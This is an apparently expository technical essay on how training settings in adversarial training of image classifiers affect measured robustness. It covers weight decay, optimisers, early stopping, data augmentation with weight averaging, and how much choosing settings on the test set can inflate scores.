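Batch size matters mainly because it interacts with the learning rate. Pang and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet for 110 epochs with different batch sizes, keeping the learning rate fixed at 0.1. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 54.69% with batches of 64, 56.60% with 128, 52.90% with 256 and 50.17% with 512.

The 6.4-point loss is weaker evidence for 128 than it appears, because batches of 512 also mean a quarter as many updates over the same number of epochs. A standard correction is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. With a learning rate of 0.4, the batch of 512 reached 55.49%, recovering most of the loss. The small network also improved with the correction, from 50.69% to 53.36%.

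The 2021 code page for *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* lists batch size as insignificant. That is reasonable for someone who rescales the learning rate, but a researcher who doubles the batch size to use a bigger processor and changes nothing else could lose several points.

### Weight decay

Weight decay had the largest effect of any optimiser setting that Pang and colleagues examined, even though they only compared values already in common use. For the Wide ResNet:

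| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Robust accuracy rises by 7.2 points under PGD-10 and by 5.8 under AutoAttack between the lowest weight decay and the highest. Clean accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points, so someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would see no reason to prefer one value over another. A Wide ResNet twice as wide gave similar gains of 7.8 points under PGD-10 and 5.7 under AutoAttack.

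A small weight decay lowers robust accuracy partly because the network, though it learns faster at first, starts robust overfitting before the learning rate drops at epoch 100. To test whether timing fully explained the gap, Pang and colleagues moved the drop to epoch 40 for the two smaller values, just before those networks began to overfit. Their clean accuracy then matched that of the network trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, but their robust accuracy was still lower. Pang and colleagues also plotted slices through the space around individual images and found that the larger weight decay left more distance between the image and the nearest wrong label.

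Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 helped two faster training methods less, adding 1.1 points under AutoAttack for one that ran for 15 epochs and 1.4 points for one that ran for 24. This may be because shorter training leaves less time for overfitting, but the methods also differ in other ways.

Rice and colleagues had earlier found little to gain from changing weight decay. Their search started at 0.0005 and went up in large steps to values thousands of times higher, and its best checkpoint scored 53.6%, against 53.3% for their baseline. This is compatible with the later result, because robust accuracy improves up to about 0.0005, the lowest value they tried, and seems to gain little beyond it.

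### Optimiser

SGD with momentum is the default optimiser, and Pang and colleagues found no good reason to change it. The small network scored 48.51% under AutoAttack when trained with it, and between 48.22% and 48.51% when trained with three close variants. One variant uses Nesterov momentum, which changes how the previous step enters the update, and the other two centre the gradients.

Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, scored 44.04%, and its variant AdamW 42.39%. On the Wide ResNet, SGD scored 52.19%, Adam 46.52% and AdamW 45.79%. Clean accuracy again did not reliably reflect the loss of robustness, since Adam's was slightly higher than SGD's on the small network (83.20% against 82.52%).

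The gap is weaker evidence against Adam than its size suggests. The study reports a single initial learning rate for Adam and AdamW, 0.0001, and combines it with a schedule that earlier work had developed for SGD. The best learning rate, schedule and weight decay depend on the optimiser, so a fair comparison would tune them for each one. Pang and colleagues limit their conclusion to schedules with sudden drops. The results are enough for a researcher who wants a working recipe, but a paper that proposes a new optimiser for adversarial training couldn't use them as its Adam baseline.

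### Attack settings during training

The training attack is usually PGD with ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, a little stronger than the seven-step attack Mądry and colleagues used.

Training with fewer attack steps saves time, but a network trained against a one-step attack can suddenly learn to resist only that attack. This is called catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it shows up even on the training images when they are attacked with several steps of PGD. Rice and colleagues had this problem when they trained for 200 epochs with the recommended one-step size of 10/255. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented it, but robust overfitting still lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 40.2%.

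Some methods instead stop the attack on each image a set number of steps after the classifier first misclassifies it, so the network trains on milder examples. Pang and colleagues tested three versions on both networks. Clean accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points, but robustness under AutoAttack fell by 2 to 3.

Training can also start with a small perturbation budget that increases to 8/255 over the first 10 to 20 epochs. This changed the AutoAttack score by at most half a point, as did gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training.

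A less visible setting is which mean and variance a batch normalisation layer uses to rescale its inputs while the program builds the training attack. The layer can use those of the current batch or stored averages. TRADES uses stored averages, and Rice and colleagues used the current batch. Across six network types, switching to stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points in either direction. Pang and colleagues recommend stored averages for that reason.

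### When to stop

All of these settings affect peak robust accuracy, but stopping too late can undo most of the gain. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet and measured its robust accuracy throughout training. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, then declined to an average of 48.6% over the last five epochs, 8.2 points below the peak.

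Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Accuracy on the attacked training images also kept rising. In the log of the small network mentioned above, it rose from 56.3% at the peak to 63.9% at the end, 45 epochs later, while robust accuracy on the test images fell from 52.6% to 48.1%. A researcher cannot detect the problem from any measurement on the training images or on unaltered test images.

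Robust accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It fell on ImageNet too, and when the size of a perturbation was measured differently. Doubling the network's width raised the CIFAR-10 peak to 58.2%, but the final score was 51.2%, so the loss was almost as large. Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting, including stronger weight decay and extra data augmentation, and none of them alone improved on early stopping.

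This changed how people read earlier results, such as the 56.6% robust accuracy reported by TRADES, which most researchers had taken as a real advance over plain adversarial training. The released TRADES code stopped after 76 epochs, one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues ran the same code for a full 200-epoch schedule, robust accuracy was 55.9% at the best checkpoint and 49.4% at the last. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint and tested with the same attack, reached 57.7%. A slightly stronger attack lowered the best-checkpoint accuracies to 55.0% for TRADES and 56.8% for plain adversarial training, which is where the peak of 56.8% comes from. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match practically all the gains that newer methods had claimed over plain adversarial training.

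### Stopping without the test images

Those peaks were picked by their accuracy on the test images, so Rice and colleagues ran a control. They set aside 1,000 training images, trained a small network on the other 49,000, and attacked the held-out images after every epoch. The checkpoint that scored best on the held-out images had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set.

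Early stopping added 8.2 points on the Wide ResNet, while using the test images to decide where to stop added 0.2 points, or 20 images, on the small network. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the networks differ. Judging by the small network's log, early stopping added about 4.5 points there, which is still more than twenty times the gain from using the test images.

The second effect is probably so small because the checkpoints near the peak come from one run and have nearly the same weights. They make mostly the same mistakes, so luck can add little to the score of the one chosen. In the log, the network scored 52.6%, 52.6%, 52.1%, 52.4% and 52.6% in the five epochs around the peak. Robust accuracy measured on 1,000 held-out images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank these five reliably. But a wrong pick lowers robust accuracy by only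 a few tenths of a point, so the held-out images are needed only to find roughly where the peak is.

Rice and colleagues took the result as a sign that choosing a checkpoint doesn't overfit the test set much, but they still urged others to use validation sets. Their evidence for limited overfitting is thin, since it comes from one run of one small network with one training method. The 0.2-point difference couldn't have been negative, and it combines luck in the test-chosen checkpoint with noise in the choice made on the held-out images. The control is also weak evidence about choosing between separate runs with different settings, where the models are less alike and differences due to luck can be larger.

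### Weight decay and the verdict on TRADES

Pang and colleagues noticed that early stopping couldn't explain why plain adversarial training had outperformed TRADES, because TRADES had also used early stopping. Even without early stopping, the plain method as run by Rice and colleagues scored well above the figures from Mądry and colleagues.

The code explained it. TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002 and the new runs of plain adversarial training used 0.0005. The TRADES rerun had changed only the learning-rate schedule, according to the notes that come with *robust overfitting*, so it kept the lower value. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values, using the same Wide ResNet. Under AutoAttack the results were:

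| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES is ahead in both rows, by 2.2 and 1.6 points. It falls behind only when the two methods use different settings. With each method in its own published settings, including the batch normalisation mode, TRADES scored 54.58% under PGD-10 and plain adversarial training scored 56.60%. That 2.0-point deficit is close to the 1.8 points that Rice and colleagues had found.

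Early stopping is still essential for both methods, and nothing here contradicts the finding about robust overfitting. But the claim that early stopping accounts for all of TRADES's advantage looks wrong, because with equal settings TRADES still seems to score one or two points higher on this network.

With the corrected weight decay, TRADES also returned to the top of the late-2020 AutoAttack list among methods without extra data. It averaged 53.94% over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The previous leader, at 53.74%, had used a network twice as wide. At the slightly smaller budget of 0.031, TRADES averaged 54.28% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The code page lists a single model at 54.64%, so a reader who compares another method's average with that model would overestimate TRADES by about a third of a point.

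### When PGD-10 and AutoAttack disagree

AutoAttack takes too long to run after every epoch, so researchers usually choose checkpoints and settings with PGD-10 and run AutoAttack on the finished model. This works if the same settings score best under both attacks, which is mostly true when the differences between settings are large. On the small network, for example, SGD scores 4.7 points higher than Adam under PGD-10 and 4.5 points higher under AutoAttack.

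For other choices they don't. The following changes are differences between runs in the tables of Pang and colleagues:

| Change | Network | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the training attack short | Wide ResNet | −0.19 | −2.38 |
| Use Nesterov momentum | ResNet-18 | +0.20 | −0.29 |
| Raise label smoothing from 0.2 to 0.4 | Wide ResNet | +0.32 | −0.29 |
| Use a smooth activation function (Softplus) | Wide ResNet | −0.16 | +0.51 |

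(Label smoothing trains the network to put a little probability on the wrong classes, so that it becomes less confident.)

Only the first row is strong evidence. In all six runs, cutting the attack short lowered accuracy more under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, than under PGD-10, by 1.9 to 2.8 points compared with 0.2 to 1.1. A researcher who checked only clean accuracy and PGD-10 during development would see a gain of 2.7 points and a loss of 0.2 in the run shown here, and would probably adopt the change without seeing the larger loss under AutoAttack.

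The differences in the other three rows could easily be chance, because each row compares only two training runs, and repeated TRADES runs with identical settings had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.24. The rows do show that PGD-10 can't establish which of two runs is more robust when they differ by a few tenths of a point, whichever images a researcher uses. With little extra compute, researchers could choose a shortlist with PGD-10 and then run AutoAttack on the shortlist, using held-out images.

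### Which images chose the checkpoint

Pang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy from each run. They don't say which images they measured that accuracy on, but they most likely used the test images.

Pang and colleagues adapted their program from the one by Rice and colleagues. The training script in *robust overfitting* attacks all 10,000 test images after each epoch and saves the network as "best" whenever the score beats the previous record. It uses held-out images only if the user creates a validation split and adds the `--val` option, which the training command recommended by Pang and colleagues doesn't include. They also describe the scores in their weight-decay plot as "the best test accuracy". They may have changed the script, but a reader who follows the published instructions without changing this part of the script will choose the checkpoint using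 the test set, perhaps without noticing.

The main result still holds. Choosing among similar checkpoints might add a few tenths of a point to each score, and about as much with one weight decay as with another, so it can't explain a difference of six or seven points. This effect matters more for the smaller details of the recipe, such as whether label smoothing should be 0.1 or 0.2. Pang and colleagues themselves advise others to tune their settings on validation sets.

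### The best learning rate depends on the attack

Both studies tested networks mostly with attacks that use the network's gradients. Zimmer and Karame studied attackers who can't see inside the network, and found that defending against two kinds of attack requires opposite settings. Transfer attacks, like the first entries in the 2017 CIFAR-10 challenge, use adversarial examples built on the attacker's own networks, of which this study used ten. Query attacks use the target's outputs, and the study ran Square Attack with 500 queries per image, a tenth as many as in AutoAttack.

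They trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way, without attacked images, and varied the learning rate. Averaged over three runs, a single network gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transfer attack | Under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The explanation they offer is curvature. A low learning rate lets training settle in a narrow valley of the loss, and such networks also tend to have a loss that bends sharply as the input image changes. The attacker's own networks have smoother losses, so their gradients point in different directions from the target's, and the adversarial examples transfer badly. Against a query attack, however, sharp bends are a weakness. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image, $\sigma$ the largest curvature there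 and $c$ the increase in loss the attacker needs. A bound from earlier work puts the size of the required change $\delta$ at

$$\|\delta\| \geq \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}.$$

The guaranteed minimum shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. For instance, with $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 4$, it is 0.25 without curvature and 0.125 with $\sigma = 4$.

The study's largest effects, 64 points for transfer attacks and 28 for query attacks, are differences between the best and worst learning rates tried, measured on groups of networks that vote together. A single network at the usual rate of 0.1 is close to the best result against query attacks. The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the gains against transfer attacks were much smaller, from 11% at a rate of 0.1 to 20% at 0.001.

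Tuning the optimiser settings doesn't replace adversarial training. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size for a good compromise. The single network they chose had 87% accuracy on clean images, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. An adversarially trained network had 86%, 69% and 68%. The study varied the settings only for ordinary training, so it doesn't show whether the best learning rate for adversarial training depends on the attack in the same way.

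Researchers can use a validation set for one choice and still make another on the test set, as Zimmer and Karame appear to have done. They held out 20% of the training data and stopped training early, presumably using those images to choose the checkpoint within each run. But they ran their attacks on 1,000 test images and searched for high robust accuracy under those attacks, so they appear to have used test images to choose among the 100 combinations.

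## Choosing data augmentation

Random crops of the training images can add more robustness than a good weight decay. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added them to the adversarial training of a Wide ResNet, and robust accuracy rose by 11 points. Nearly everyone uses random crops, but it is less clear whether more elaborate augmentation helps. The usual answer changed from no to yes between 2020 and 2021.

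### The methods and their settings

Data augmentation means changing each training image at random, so the network rarely gets exactly the same image twice. In adversarial training, the program usually changes the image first and then attacks the result. Rebuffi and colleagues found the opposite order significantly worse, because pasting over part of an attacked image destroys part of the attack.

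The common methods differ a lot in how many settings a researcher has to choose:

- Crop-and-flip adds four pixels of padding on each side, cuts a random 32 by 32 square out of the enlarged image, and mirrors it half the time. Most people keep these values, so there is nothing to search.
- Cutout blanks out a square at a random position. Its setting is the side of the square, called the patch length.
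- MixUp blends two whole images and their labels. Its setting is the mixing rate α, explained below.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another and divides the label by area. A frog picture with a quarter of its area covered by a ship counts as 75% frog and 25% ship. The setting is the patch size, or the distribution from which the program draws it.
- AutoAugment applies combinations of operations such as rotation and colour changes. A learning program chose the combinations for high clean accuracy. Repeating that search for adversarial training would take far too much computation for most groups, so they use the published policy.
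- RandAugment draws from a similar pool of operations but has only two settings, the number of operations per image and their overall strength.
- IDBH, short for "Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness", comes from Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*. It applies a flip, a crop, a change of colour or shape, and an erased rectangle, each with its own probability and most with their own range of strengths.

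For MixUp, the program draws a weight $w$ from a Beta(α, α) distribution and trains on

$$x' = w\,x_i + (1-w)\,x_j, \qquad y' = w\,y_i + (1-w)\,y_j.$$

A small α gives mostly lopsided blends. At α = 0.2, the fainter image gets less than a tenth of the weight about two-thirds of the time. At α = 1, this happens a fifth of the time, and higher values bring the blends closer to half and half.

Another setting, easy to overlook, is how often to apply the augmentation. *Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) tested five methods at increasing probabilities and found that the probability significantly affected robustness. The newer methods helped only when combined with classical ones such as flips, and could reduce robustness when used alone.

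### Why Cutout and MixUp lost in 2020

Rice and colleagues trained ResNet-18s using Cutout with patch lengths from 2 to 20 and MixUp with α from 0.2 to 2.0. The best values were a patch length of 14 and an α of 1.4. At the end of training, robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, compared with 53.1% for early stopping on held-out images, so neither could replace early stopping.

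Neither Cutout nor MixUp improved robust accuracy much. The best checkpoints scored 53.3% with Cutout, 53.7% with MixUp and 53.3% with ordinary augmentation. MixUp's lead of 0.4 points amounts to 40 images in a single run and is smaller than the standard error of either score. MixUp also lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 81.8% to 81.0%.

Rice and colleagues don't explicitly say which images they used to pick 14 and 1.4 as the best values, but they most likely used the test images. Their plots of both sweeps show scores only on the training and test sets, and the paper mentions a validation set only for early stopping.

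Choosing the patch length by test score could only improve Cutout's result, while the early-stopped network scored 53.1% without any selection on the test images. This makes Cutout's loss more convincing. If the patch length had been chosen on a separate validation split, Cutout would probably have been level with the early-stopped network or slightly further behind.

This argument covers only the settings and the recipe in the sweep, and no choice of images could show what Cutout or MixUp would do in a different kind of training run. The two "best" values also seem to be those with the highest score at the end of training, so another patch length might have had a higher peak.

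### How weight averaging changed the result

Rebuffi and colleagues wanted to know why augmentation didn't improve robustness when extra training images clearly did, since augmentation is supposed to imitate extra images. They suspected that augmentation was producing a benefit that the usual training procedure lost, and they used weight averaging to preserve it.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, $\theta'$, and after each update moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

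$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

Training continues on $\theta$ as usual, but the researcher tests the average, $\theta'$. With their τ of 0.999, $\theta'$ depends mostly on the last thousand or so updates, which is about ten epochs at their batch size of 512.

The results for a Wide ResNet show how much depends on the combination:

| Training images | Latest weights | Averaged weights |
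|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Random crops | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

(The 52.5% is implied by another result: two CutMix networks voting together scored 56.35%, which was 3.82 points above one alone.)

CutMix is about a point worse than random crops with the latest weights, roughly as one would expect from the 2020 paper, but 3.1 points better with averaged weights. On the largest network tested, which has 267 million weights, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 60.07%, the record at the time without extra data.

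Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that averaging weights works like a vote among models. Adversarially trained networks tend to behave almost linearly over small distances, and for a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the predictions. A vote helps if the models are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues checked this on three snapshots from one CutMix run. The snapshots had nearly the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made.

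Robust overfitting makes averaging model snapshots less effective because the later snapshots are worse. With random crops, a longer average includes more of these poor snapshots, and the best τ was 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays flat after the learning rate drops, and every tested increase in τ helped.

The best settings also changed. MixUp did best at α = 0.2 in the new recipe, compared with 1.4 in the earlier paper. One possible explanation is that, without averaging, MixUp needs strong blends to delay robust overfitting until the end of training, even though they make the images harder to fit and so lower the peak. A researcher who reused 1.4 in the new recipe would have tested MixUp at a poor setting.

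### The recipe or the split?

The two studies also chose their settings differently. Rebuffi and colleagues set aside 1,024 images and trained two networks for each setting. They stopped training each network at its best PGD-40 score on the held-out images and kept the one with the higher score. They measured robust accuracy on the test set only after this selection, using a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. An earlier version of the paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), says they tuned every method this way, including the random-crop baseline.

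The new split can't explain the reversal, since choosing on held-out images should have made it slightly harder for augmentation to show a benefit. The training recipe changed far more. It used TRADES instead of plain adversarial training, a much larger network with a different activation function, 400 epochs instead of 200, and averaged weights. Averaging probably mattered most, since CutMix still did worse than random crops with every change except averaging.

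The 1,024 held-out images were too few to reliably distinguish two patch lengths whose scores differed by half a point. The 3-point gain doesn't depend on differences that small, and the final comparison used all 10,000 test images.

The researchers don't seem to have chosen their settings by test accuracy. They did have the scores at some point, since the paper plots test accuracy for its sweeps of α and patch length. But Cutout did best on the test set at a patch length of 20, and their default was 16. Their main CutMix results also draw the patch size at random instead of using the best fixed length from the plot.

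They also used the held-out images to test the RandAugment operations one at a time. Three of them, Invert, Posterize and Solarize, clearly hurt robustness; inverting the colours lowered it by 5 to 7 points. They dropped all three and searched again over 12 combinations of the number and strength of operations. Robust accuracy rose from 55.46% to 56.51%, and adding CutMix brought it to 58.09%, which is 0.6 points above CutMix alone. That 0.6-point gain is small enough to be mostly luck, even with a clean split.

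The voting explanation also has a weakness. Li and Spratling tested CutMix with and without averaging on a ResNet-18, using plain adversarial training. Without averaging, CutMix beat crop-and-flip by 1.5 points (49.73% against 48.21%), and averaging added about a point to both. On a very narrow Wide ResNet, CutMix matched crop-and-flip without averaging and was slightly worse with it. The large joint effect may therefore require a large network, TRADES, or some other part of that recipe.

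### Later papers and their searches

Li and Spratling argued that augmentation designed for adversarial training could work without averaging. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) had made AutoAugment work with DAJAT, a method that trains on a plain and a heavily altered copy of each image together. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) introduced SimpleAT, which combines IDBH with a new loss and learning-rate schedule.

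| Paper | Size of the search | Images used to choose | Gain over crop-and-flip under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Spratling | Up to 80 IDBH schedules per network | Checkpoint: test images. Schedule: not stated | +2.5 (ResNet-18), +2.4 (Wide ResNet) |
| Addepalli and colleagues | Published AutoAugment policy; one to three altered copies per image | Not stated in the main text | +1.7 (ResNet-18), +1.6 (Wide ResNet) |
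| Liu | IDBH's default settings; search over the new loss's settings not stated | Not stated | About +3 (ResNet-18) |

The first row compares best checkpoints. The second compares training on two altered copies of each image with the same training on crop-and-flip alone. The third compares last checkpoints from runs that used the same loss and schedule.

The 80 schedules come from a grid of eight crop settings, two sets of colour and shape changes, and five erasing settings. Li and Spratling wanted a wide range because they had found that augmentation can be too hard. They define hardness as

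$$\text{hardness} = \frac{R(M, D_{\text{test}})}{R(M, D'_{\text{test}})},$$

where $R$ is robust accuracy, $M$ is a network trained without augmentation, and $D'_{\text{test}}$ is the test set after augmentation. Their network had 46.93% robust accuracy on the ordinary test images and about 30% after a rotation of 15 degrees, so that rotation has a hardness of about 1.56. As hardness rises, robust accuracy at the end of training first goes up, usually at some cost in clean accuracy, and then both fall. More varied augmentation, at the same hardness, generally improved both.

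The turning point depends heavily on the network. The best Cutout patch was 8 pixels wide for the narrow Wide ResNet and 20 for the ResNet-18. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning every method for every network, which multiplies the number of choices. *AROID* (2023) instead trains a second model to choose the augmentation while the classifier is learning, so that the hardness can adapt to the network.

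(The hardness formula uses the test images directly. This is a mild form of leakage, since it only sets the strengths for a preliminary experiment, but held-out images would have done just as well.)

The unequal tuning effort weakens the IDBH comparison more. Crop-and-flip was tried with one setting, CutMix with six, Cutout with thirteen and IDBH with up to eighty. If Li and Spratling ranked the schedules on the test images, which seems likely given how they chose checkpoints, IDBH had by far the most chances to score well by luck. They averaged each result over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points. Averaging reduces the random variation from training, but it doesn't correct for a schedule that happens to suit these particular 10,000 images, because every run is tested on the same ones.

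Luck probably doesn't account for the whole gain over crop-and-flip, because IDBH also improved results in settings it wasn't tuned for. Li and Spratling lacked the resources to tune it for the full-size Wide ResNet, so they reused the ResNet-18 schedule, which still gained 2.4 points. The same schedule gained 1.1 points on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with its own test images. The lead over CutMix is less secure. It is 1.0 points on the ResNet-18, where IDBH had over ten times as many settings to choose from as CutMix did.

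Liu's result also supports IDBH. SimpleAT's robust accuracy was highest at the last checkpoint, so Liu did not need to choose among checkpoints and used the IDBH settings as published. But if the original search for those settings used the CIFAR-10 test images, Liu's network was indirectly tuned on them too. This can happen to any researcher who reuses published settings, even with a clean split of their own.

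### Baselines and attacks

The size of a gain also depends on how well the authors trained the baseline. Addepalli and colleagues compared DAJAT with a strong version of TRADES that included weight averaging. On a ResNet-18, with 110 epochs each, DAJAT led by 1.8 points under AutoAttack (51.48% against 49.67%). Training TRADES for 200 epochs raised it to 51.45% and cut the lead to 0.03 points, though the 110-epoch DAJAT model was still 4 points better on clean images and had used about half the training time. With 200 epochs and a stronger training attack, DAJAT reached 52.50%.

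Their experiments leave some doubt about how much AutoAugment itself contributes. Used alone, it lowered robust accuracy under the strong GAMA attack from 50.00% to 48.11%. It helped only when the plain and altered copies had separate batch normalisation layers; sharing the layers lowered the accuracy of a version with three altered copies from 51.81% to 43.57%. In one comparison, though, a second crop-and-flip copy did just as well as an AutoAugment copy (51.30% against 51.23%). With two extra copies, AutoAugment was ahead by 0.6 points, but another run with two crop-and-flip copies scored only 49.88%. AutoAugment improved clean accuracy more consistently, by 1 to 2 points.

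Checkpoint choice can distort a comparison between papers even more. Liu's table for the Wide ResNet lists IDBH at 54.10% and SimpleAT at 54.55%, or 55.95% with weight averaging. The IDBH figure matches the last checkpoint of a run by Li and Spratling that used weight averaging. The best checkpoint of that run scored 57.70%, which would put IDBH ahead of both versions of SimpleAT. Most of the 3.6-point difference comes from robust overfitting.

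AutoAugment also shows how PGD can mislead a search. Tack and colleagues had reported, using PGD, that it greatly improved robustness. Li and Spratling repeated the experiment and found a similar gain under PGD, but under AutoAttack the final network scored 48.71%, only half a point above early-stopped crop-and-flip. On the narrow Wide ResNet, the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy under PGD-10 scored 42.62% under AutoAttack, while the last checkpoint scored 43.28%.

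The term "AutoAugment" doesn't always refer to the same method. The original version includes flips, crops and Cutout, but some robustness papers seem to have used only its colour and shape operations. Li and Spratling suspect that this difference explains part of the disagreement over whether AutoAugment helps.

### When there are more images to train on

Augmentation becomes less useful once the training set grows. Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images and found that CutMix then lowered the robust accuracy of their smaller Wide ResNet from 63.05% to 62.06%. CutMix still helped the largest network, raising its robust accuracy from 65.88% to 66.56%. They think the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn from both the new images and the altered ones.

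With a million generated images, the choice of augmentation makes little difference. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which set the 70.69% record, compared Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment, RandAugment and IDBH on a Wide ResNet. Cutout and IDBH did slightly better than the others, with IDBH at 63.24% under AutoAttack. The researchers noted that this contradicted earlier work, suggested that the benefit of augmentation may depend on the implementation, and returned to the common augmentation as their default.

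## How much choosing on the test set can raise a score

A researcher who tries enough settings on the same 10,000 test images can gain half a percentage point of robust accuracy by luck alone, as much as some published gains from augmentation. The number of settings needed depends mostly on how often the trained models fail on the same images.

### The noise in a single score

Start with one classifier that nobody chose by its test score. Let $p$ be its true robust accuracy, meaning the share of all images from the same source that it would classify correctly under attack. Each of the $n$ test images then works like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability $p$. The measured accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

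$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is the standard error. For $p = 0.55$ and $n = 10{,}000$ it is 0.50 percentage points, so the score lands within one point of the truth about 95% of the time. The exact accuracy hardly matters (at 73.7% the standard error is 0.44 points), but the number of images does. With 1,000 images it is about 1.6 points.

AutoAttack adds a little noise because it starts from random points. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models, and each model's robust accuracy barely changed, so the calculations below ignore this noise.

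### The best of k settings

Now suppose the researcher trains $k$ models with different settings, all with the same true accuracy. Each model's score is still right on average, but the highest score tends to be too high. For example, if each of two scores is equally likely to be a bit too high or a bit too low, independently of the other, the higher one is too high three times out of four.

For normally distributed errors, the expected excess is the average of the highest of $k$ independent errors. The highest is below some value $v$ only if all $k$ are, so if $F(v)$ is the probability for one error, the probability for the highest is $F(v)^k$. The average can then be computed by numerical integration. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces values for up to ten options from the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler. On average, the best-scoring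 of three equal options looks 0.85 standard errors better than it is, and the best-scoring of ten looks 1.54 better. The same integral gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000.

At 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the excess is 0.8 points for 10 settings, 1.2 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000, so going from 100 settings to 1,000 adds only 0.4 points. The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images, so testing on 1,000 images instead of 10,000 makes it 3.2 times as large.

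### Models that fail on the same images

These figures are too high for real models, because they assume that each model's errors are independent of the others'. Some test images are hard for nearly every network. If the test set happens to contain more of them than usual, every score goes down and the ranking stays the same.

To separate the two kinds of luck, write the score of setting $i$ as

$$\text{score}_i = a_i + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right).$$

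Here $a_i$ is the true accuracy, $W$ is the luck that all the models share, and $Z_i$ is the luck of model $i$ alone. Both kinds of luck have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two models' errors. (This is a standard way to write equally correlated normal variables; *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses it too.) The shared part $W$ can't affect which model wins, and it averages to zero. Only the models' own luck contributes to the excess, which therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

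| Settings tried | Independent errors | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

(All values are in percentage points, for equally good settings at 55% robust accuracy on 10,000 images.)

Luck can add half a point when choosing among four settings if their errors are independent, or among about 50 if ρ is 0.8. At 71% robust accuracy and the same ρ, the best of twenty equally good settings gains 0.38 points on average. Peng and colleagues took the record in 2023 by the same margin, but this is not evidence that they got their lead this way.

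The correlation is easier to picture as disagreement. If two models have the same accuracy $p$, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the images, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

At 55% accuracy, a ρ of 0.8 means the models disagree on about 1,000 of the 10,000 images, and each is right on about 500 of those.

Repeated training runs give a rough estimate of ρ. If runs that differ only in the random seed have the same true accuracy, their scores on the same images differ only through each run's own luck, so the standard deviation between them should be about $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023), five runs of plain adversarial training had a standard deviation of 0.18 points under a 100-step PGD attack, and five runs of the paper's own method had 0.13, which imply a ρ of 0.87 and 0.93. In *Consistency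 Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), five seeds of one method had standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.28 points depending on the attack, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.7 to 0.75. Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

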